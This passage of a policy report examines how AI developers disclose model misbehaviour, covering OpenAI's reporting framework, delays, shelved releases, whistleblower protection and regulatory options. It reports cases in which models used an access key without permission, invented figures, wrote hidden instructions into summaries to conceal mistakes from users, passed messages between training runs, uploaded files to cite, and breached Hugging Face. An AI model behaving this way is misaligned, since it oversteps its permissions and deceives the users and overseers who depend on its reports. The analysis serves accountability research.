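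The share of the same reports warning about AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports described a specific risk and concrete measures to deal with it.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases. Less than two weeks earlier, outside researchers had published a report on its agents' posts on the German wiki. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could put several cases into one report or a new model's system card.

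The framework covers behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, its instructions or its safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI, quoted in Financial Express, says it publishes cases because they may warn other developers of a problem they are about to face, reveal a weak safeguard or challenge assumptions about how models behave. A harmless case could meet any of these criteria.

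OpenAI's deadlines for publishing reports depend on how much investigation a case needs, so severity affects the timing only indirectly. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. OpenAI said it would have treated the breach of Hugging Face as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

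It is reasonable to take longer to report a severe failure, because the developer may need to warn victims first and an early account could help attackers exploit an unfixed weakness. But this means OpenAI can wait longest to report the failures that outsiders most need to know about. Publishing a short notice first and the details later would avoid most of this problem.

The table lists the first six cases, with discovery dates from Financial Express.

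| What the models did | Discovered (2026) | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model put unrelated instructions into 27 task summaries | 9 August | 38 |
| Models wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users, during training of GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 69 |
| A model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the earnings figures it could not find | 25 May | 114 |
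| An unreleased model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | 25 May | 114 |
| Models used an internal software repository to pass messages between separate training runs | 25 May | 114 |
| Agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through public websites | 16 April | 153 |

None of the six seems to have done much harm, but the delays mattered. If OpenAI had treated the message-passing case as a minor investigation and met its new target, it would have published by about 10 June, a month before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A public report might have led someone outside OpenAI to ask what else the models were doing, although its own staff had missed the same warning.

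Some cases also took a long time to find. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an October 2025 upload made to create a citation. If this is the upload in the table, OpenAI discovered it about seven months later. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that kind of delay.

OpenAI warned that the six cases do not indicate how often its models misbehave. It clearly chose which cases to report. It told California of more than 80 losses of control, though it may have counted those differently. Future cases may also be harder to find. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests, the reasoning its Astra model writes as it works revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than the previous model's did.

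The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still hide a failure. But now that it has promised to publish, people will probably judge it more harshly if someone else exposes a failure it hid, which gives it a stronger reason to disclose.

### Test results that developers publish, delay or leave out

Anthropic has often published unflattering findings about its own models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail test, describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as agents. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results at the same time (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). A competitor has a reason to look hard for faults, but each company could test only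 the other's public models, and the main cause of the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model.

Anthropic also published its findings sooner than OpenAI. It announced its July 2026 breaches six days after discovering them, though the earliest had happened in April. The Indian Express names Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents months after they happened. Google is not on that list, which could mean it had fewer incidents, found fewer or disclosed fewer.

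Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish test results in a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later, when people were already using the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Each company justified publishing late or not at all partly by its own label for the release, "experimental" or "not frontier".

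A result can also be missing because the developer never releases the model. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

System cards and the risk summaries that California requires normally come out when a developer releases a model, so a finding bad enough to stop a release can stay private. If a developer tests ten models and shelves the worst, its system cards describe only the other nine, and the published results look safer than the full test results. OpenAI's framework could fill this gap because it covers behaviour seen in testing, but only if OpenAI's staff choose to publish.

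The decision to shelve the model also qualifies the earlier argument that developers gain by not testing. OpenAI ran the tests and then gave up revenue because of them. But officials were already investigating the company over the Hugging Face breach, so another public failure would have been unusually damaging.

Some problems appear only after release. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited, monitored use of a new model had revealed problems. It paused access, wrote new tests based on them, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. The limited release made the problems easier to admit because few customers depended on the model yet.

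### Confidential reports to a third party

A hypothetical failure helps compare the rules meant to increase reporting. Suppose a developer would lose $20 million by disclosing the failure. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that someone else exposes the failure, which would cost the developer $60 million. The expected cost of keeping quiet is therefore $12 million, less than the $20 million cost of disclosing, so a developer that cares only about these losses keeps quiet.

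A confidential scheme makes disclosure less damaging to a company, because customers and competitors do not hear about the failure. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs a site where companies can report AI incidents in confidence, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. But the site concentrates on malicious acts such as tampering with models and cloning voices, which are easier for a company to report than harm caused by its own model.

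Confidentiality alone may not make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a confidential report costs the developer $5 million in staff time and dealings with officials. If there is still a 20% chance that a journalist discovers the failure, and exposure still costs $60 million, the developer's expected cost is 5 + 0.2 × 60 = $17 million, compared with $12 million for staying silent. Reporting is cheaper than silence only if it also reduces the cost of later exposure to less than $35 million. So the scheme needs to let the developer prove that it reported promptly, and courts and regulators need to give it credit for this.

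Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, for a national incident database through which companies could alert the government to new threats. The Future Society (2026) acknowledges in its report on an Athens roundtable that it is hard to give companies an effective incentive to disclose incidents.

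### Protection for people who report

Aviation has the best-known scheme for protecting people who report safety problems. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but only their own company had heard about it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. In 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

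NASA removes names from the reports before sharing what it has learned. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting schemes in safety-critical industries and considers whether a regulator or another agency should run one for AI.

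Protecting staff who report mistakes can greatly increase reporting. Denmark's air traffic control company, Naviair, received 15 reports in the year before a 2001 law introduced such protection and, by its own account, 980 in the year after. Research from other safety-critical fields, cited by Chincholikar and Chawla, also suggests that the number of recorded incidents depends heavily on the incentives to report them.

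More reports do not necessarily mean safer flying. Denmark's 65-fold increase in reports in one year did not reflect an equal increase in danger, and the figures don't show how much safer flying became afterwards. NASA has received more than two million reports, but it can't use them to measure how common a hazard is because they are voluntary.

For AI, this protection would make disclosure less risky for employees and so make the company more likely to be exposed. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But a pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA controls, whereas an AI researcher may fear losing a job, shares or future work in a small industry. A ban on retaliation is hard to enforce when employers retaliate by not offering someone a job.

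The waiver might also exclude the most important cases. If AI regulators copied the FAA's exceptions, the waiver could protect someone who reported agents exchanging forbidden messages in May, but probably not someone who reported the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

### Mandatory incident reports

A duty to report increases the penalty for exposure, because a developer that stayed silent can be fined as well as blamed for the failure. In the invented case, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million raises the expected cost of silence only from $12 million to $12.2 million. The fine would have to exceed $40 million for the developer to gain by reporting. Smaller fines could still persuade developers to report if they want to obey the law or fear that a violation would lead to further investigation.

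CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports and sending them to an independent body. A legal duty to report needs a threshold, so it excludes near misses and minor incidents, some of which a voluntary channel could collect. A voluntary channel alone would probably miss the severe failures that developers most want to hide.

A legal duty to report can also fail when everyone complies, because it may discourage developers from testing. Even if developers do report, the public may not find out much. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will report serious incidents to regulators but not to the public. The reports would affect regulators' penalties, but users and investors would learn nothing from them.

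### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer make it more likely that an undisclosed failure will be exposed. In the invented case, the developer gains by disclosing once the chance of exposure passes one in three. Evaluators can also see which tests the developer has run, so its silence about a test they know of would start to look suspicious. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

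The effect depends on what the evaluators can see and what they can publish. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluators can pick lenient ones, and those who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. If the developer can block publication, having evaluators barely changes the chance that the public will hear about a failure. The developer can also keep its riskiest work away from them. Investigators who spent six days at OpenAI already knew there had been a breach and what to look for. Evaluators looking for unknown failures would need much more time and access to complete logs.

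These problems are easier to solve if a regulator appoints the evaluators and they report directly to the regulator. The regulator would then know about a failure even if the developer didn't report it, so the developer would have a reason to disclose it publicly before the regulator did.

### Securities guidance on AI incidents

The SEC could tell companies when an AI incident is material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the current reports companies must file, as the SEC did for cyber incidents in 2023. Investors could then sue a company that had hidden an incident covered by the guidance, which would increase the penalty if the incident came to light. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the SEC has so far declined to write AI-specific disclosure rules and relies on the general test of materiality.

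Disclosure in financial filings can change how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after companies had to include their safety records in financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so showing them to investors seems to have helped. However, mining injuries are easier to count than AI incidents, and companies had to report them whether or not they were material.

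An AI rule that kept the materiality test would still miss many harms to outsiders, and it would not apply to OpenAI while the company remains unlisted. Guidance can also produce empty warnings. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks regardless of how exposed they were, and the link between their warnings and later breaches weakened. A rule that required companies to describe specific incidents would be harder to satisfy with a standard paragraph, especially if it covered incidents that harmed anyone, not only those that imposed a cost on the company.
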